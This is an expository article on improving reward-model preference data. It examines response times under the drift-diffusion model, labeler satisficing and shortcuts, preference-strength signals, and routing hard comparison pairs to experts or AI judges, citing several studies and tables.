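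The method also needed some known answers. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was consistently wrong, then reversed its verdicts on those. This is possible for puzzles like the Linda problem because they have a right answer. On a question of taste, a judge that overrules most labelers may just have different taste.

### What response times could add

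The learner might be able to use response time to estimate how informative an answer is, without needing a judge or a known reward. The theory behind this is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to explain choices between two options.

In this model, evidence builds up while a person decides. It drifts toward the better option at an average speed equal to the reward gap Δ, with random movement along the way. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold a in favor of either option. This gives two formulas:

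P(better option) = σ(2aΔ)

Average decision time = a × tanh(aΔ)/Δ

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. When the gap is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2a, so a person with a lower threshold decides faster but less reliably.

The table shows what this implies for a threshold of 1. The last column compares how much the learner finds out about the gap with and without response times. It follows from the error formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025).

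| Gap | Picks the better option | Average time | Information with times, relative to choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Response times add the most information on easy pairs. Nearly everyone makes the same choice there, so the choices don't show whether the preference is strong or very strong, but their speed does. Response times add almost nothing on close pairs, so they wouldn't do much to improve answers to near-identical pairs, but they could reduce the need to ask about close calls.

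Response times can also separate β from the gap. Suppose a careful labeler with a threshold of 1 faces a gap of 0.5, and a hasty labeler with a threshold of 0.5 faces a gap of 1. Both pick the better option 73% of the time, but the careful one takes 0.92 units of time on average and the hasty one 0.23. With enough answers from both, a learner could work out each labeler's threshold and gap.

However, the learner can't do this from a single answer, and current methods mostly assume the threshold is known or that everyone shares it. If a learner wrongly assumed the hasty labeler had a threshold of 1, it would estimate a gap of 0.5 from the choices alone and 2 from choices and times together, when the true gap is 1. Adding response times would then replace an underestimate with an overestimate.

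### Do response times help in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from simulated response times. Sawarni and colleagues used a public collection of AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times by running the drift-diffusion model on another AI model's scores. Their method learned those scores more accurately than one that used choices alone. This shows that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but labelers who satisfice may not.

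Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times. They then simulated a learner that had to find the participant's favorite option within a fixed amount of time. The learner misidentified the favorite less often when it used response times. The worst of the three main methods relied on choices alone and favored close pairs. Close pairs take longer to answer, so the learner can ask about fewer of them in the same time, and it also has to guess in advance which pairs are close.

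Response times may also help when labelers want different things. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer answer A by 0.5 units and 30% prefer answer B by 3 units. B has the higher average reward, but with a threshold of 1, A wins 51% of the choices. B's supporters choose faster, which shows that they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can use response times to recover the average preference, even if each labeler is anonymous and answers only once.

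The test on real data used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. When the learner had 5,000 choices that weren't labeled by person, the direction of its estimate was off by about 3.6 degrees with response times and about 6.5 degrees without them. Both errors are small, and weighing an amount of money against a delay involves far less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

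The proof also assumes all labelers share one threshold, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest answers. If even a few percent of those answers were near-instant clicks by people who hadn't read anything, the estimated threshold could fall far below the true one. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between labelers and over time.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those answered by the same person. The method sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster comparisons. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

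With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. This was the only test here with real labelers, texts and response times, and the response times didn't help, even after the researchers grouped comparisons by labeler and text length. They suspect this is because workers also had to rate the strength of their preference and explain it, which made the recorded times longer.

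### Fast because certain, or fast because careless?

Survey researchers would interpret the same response times differently. Suppose a labeler chooses between two 300-word answers after two seconds. Under the drift-diffusion model, such a fast choice suggests a very strong preference. In Conrad and colleagues' experiments, it would have triggered a warning, because two seconds is only enough time to read about six words.

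A learner that uses the drift-diffusion model can give extra weight to shortcuts. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading is both quick and consistent, so the model estimates a very strong preference for length.

The two views also lead to different predictions about hard pairs. If labelers always try equally hard, close calls will take longest. If they give up on pairs that need a lot of reading, some of the hardest pairs will get the fastest answers. A learner that treats a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference would then infer the strongest preferences on pairs that labelers had given up on.

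Two kinds of extra data would help decide between these interpretations. An interface could record how long each text was on screen and start timing the decision only when the labeler finished reading. It could also show the same pair again later with the positions swapped.

| What happened in the two seconds | Time spent reading beforehand | Choice when the pair returns with positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
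| The labeler had read both texts and had a strong preference | Several minutes | Same answer |
| The labeler guessed | Almost none | Same answer half the time |
| The labeler clicked on the first answer | Almost none | The other answer |
| The labeler picked the longer answer | Almost none | Same answer |
| The labeler saw at once that one answer was a refusal | Almost none | Same answer |

The last two rows look the same, although one is a shortcut and the other is a sensible decision. To tell them apart, a team would need to use test pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse, or check whether the labeler's other quick choices also favor the longer answer.

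Reading time is an imperfect measure too, because a text can be on the screen while the labeler looks elsewhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable responses. Eye-tracking would be practical for a few labelers in a laboratory but much harder for thousands working at home.

### Learning from the strength of a preference

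A team can also ask labelers how strong their preferences are, or infer strength from how many labelers agree. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues tried both on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. When they ranked comparisons by agreement, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher than with ordinary training on an outside test, RewardBench 2. It also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training's score. When they instead used labelers' reports of whether a preference was slight or clear, the gain was only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

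Agreement among labelers is the better signal here, but it requires four labels for each pair. If the labelers share a shortcut, their agreement will make the shortcut look like a strong preference.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking labelers which of two preferences is stronger. If a labeler prefers A to B and C to D, and says the first preference is stronger, the gap between C and D becomes a minimum for the gap between A and B. If the gaps are currently estimated at 2.0 for C over D and 2.5 for A over B, the training formula gives the strength judgment a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%. Training raises this probability by widening the gap between A and B, without changing the gap between C and D.

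In the main test, the preferences and their strengths came from AI models' scores. Chatbots trained on the strength judgments beat a standard chatbot 62.4% of the time, compared with 61.3% for chatbots trained on the score differences. In a smaller test in which GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger, the win rates were 62.2% and 56.9%, respectively.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested the method with errors that depend on difficulty. They reversed strength judgments at random, most often when the two preferences were about equally strong. If the strengths differed by d, the judgment stayed correct with probability σ(d/τ), where a higher τ means more errors. When d is 1, the judgment stays correct 73% of the time if τ is 1 and 52% of the time if τ is 16.

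As τ increased from 1 to 16, the method's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 67.2% to 69.5% when the researchers paired preferences at random, and from 80.6% to 84.3% in a version that used more weak preferences. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to labelers' errors.

That conclusion has little bearing on satisficing in ordinary comparisons, because the errors affected only the judgments of strength, not the labels for whether A is better than B. If accuracy rises as the strength judgments become closer to random, it probably doesn't depend much on them. Chittepu and colleagues suggest something similar about the version with more weak preferences, whose accuracy also rose slightly when they reversed half the judgments at random. But the reversals made the resulting chatbots worse, so the judgments evidently affect something that accuracy doesn't measure.

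People didn't supply any of these strength judgments. Asking labelers for them could mean showing four answers at once, which adds to the reading that encourages shortcuts. As with any strength scale, a labeler who misses a hidden difference may honestly report a slight preference, in which case the reward model will learn a small gap.

### Sending hard pairs to experts

If some people judge certain pairs better than other people do, a team can assign those pairs to them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four labelers who each specialized in one kind of robot behavior. Each labeler's β was high when both clips fell within their specialty and low otherwise. The table shows the robots' average reward over five runs.

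| How the learner chose labelers and pairs | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random labeler, pairs on which reward models disagree | 396 | 259 |
| Most reliable labeler, pairs on which reward models disagree | 756 | 890 |
| Most reliable labeler, pairs of similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Most reliable labeler, both criteria | 794 | 939 |

Picking the most reliable labeler more than tripled the reward on the walking task. Results on the balancing task varied a lot between runs, so those differences are less certain.

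The learner looked for similar clips because some pairs fall between specialties, and nobody judges those well. In the same way, a doctor and a lawyer might both struggle with a question about medical negligence. But the learner may learn little from similar clips, as it does from near-identical pairs. Daniels-Koch and Freedman give this as the reason balancing scored lower when the learner used similarity alone.

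Their learner knew every labeler's β for every pair. They point out that this isn't feasible with real people, whose reliability is unknown. They suggest estimating reliability from how much a person's answers vary across similar questions, which would detect guessing but not a consistent preference for longer responses.

Where a team does know who the experts are, it can be worth paying much more for their answers. If a lawyer judges contracts with a β of 1 and an ordinary labeler with a β of 0.2, one answer from the lawyer on a close pair is worth 25 from the labeler, because the information in such an answer is proportional to β². When the gap is 3 units, the lawyer's answer is still worth about five of the labeler's.

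Expertise helps most when a comparison is hard because it needs specialist reading. On a trade-off pair, a lawyer can find the clause about the roof and estimate what repairs would cost, but has no special authority on whether a tenant should accept that risk for a lower rent. Lawyers may also take shortcuts if they earn a flat rate per contract.

### Sending hard pairs to AI judges

AI judges are cheaper than lawyers and don't get tired, but they also seem to do worse on some hard pairs. For example, GPT-4's position bias was strongest when the two chatbots were evenly matched, though mistakes matter least in such close comparisons.

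For comparisons that are hard in other ways, the evidence is less direct. A 7-billion-parameter model judged Horter and colleagues' larger dataset, and its accuracy ranged from roughly chance to above 85% depending on the type of bias. A much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, judged the smaller dataset and got 98% of pairs right, with at least 93% on every type. The datasets were different, so the stronger model may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also didn't vary how hard the pairs were within each type, so their results show that a weak judge can be much less accurate on some types of bias than on others, but not that its errors increase with difficulty.

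Systems such as *RLTHF* send people the pairs that an AI labels least reliably. Labelers then face one hard pair after another, which is when Krosnick's theory predicts the most satisficing.

A team could instead have a labeler and an AI judge answer each pair, and send the pair to an expert only if they disagree. Suppose the labeler is right 70% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 62% of pairs and be right on about 90% of those, leaving 38% for the expert. But if both tend to favor the longer answer, they will often agree on the wrong answer when the longer one is worse, and those pairs won't reach the expert.
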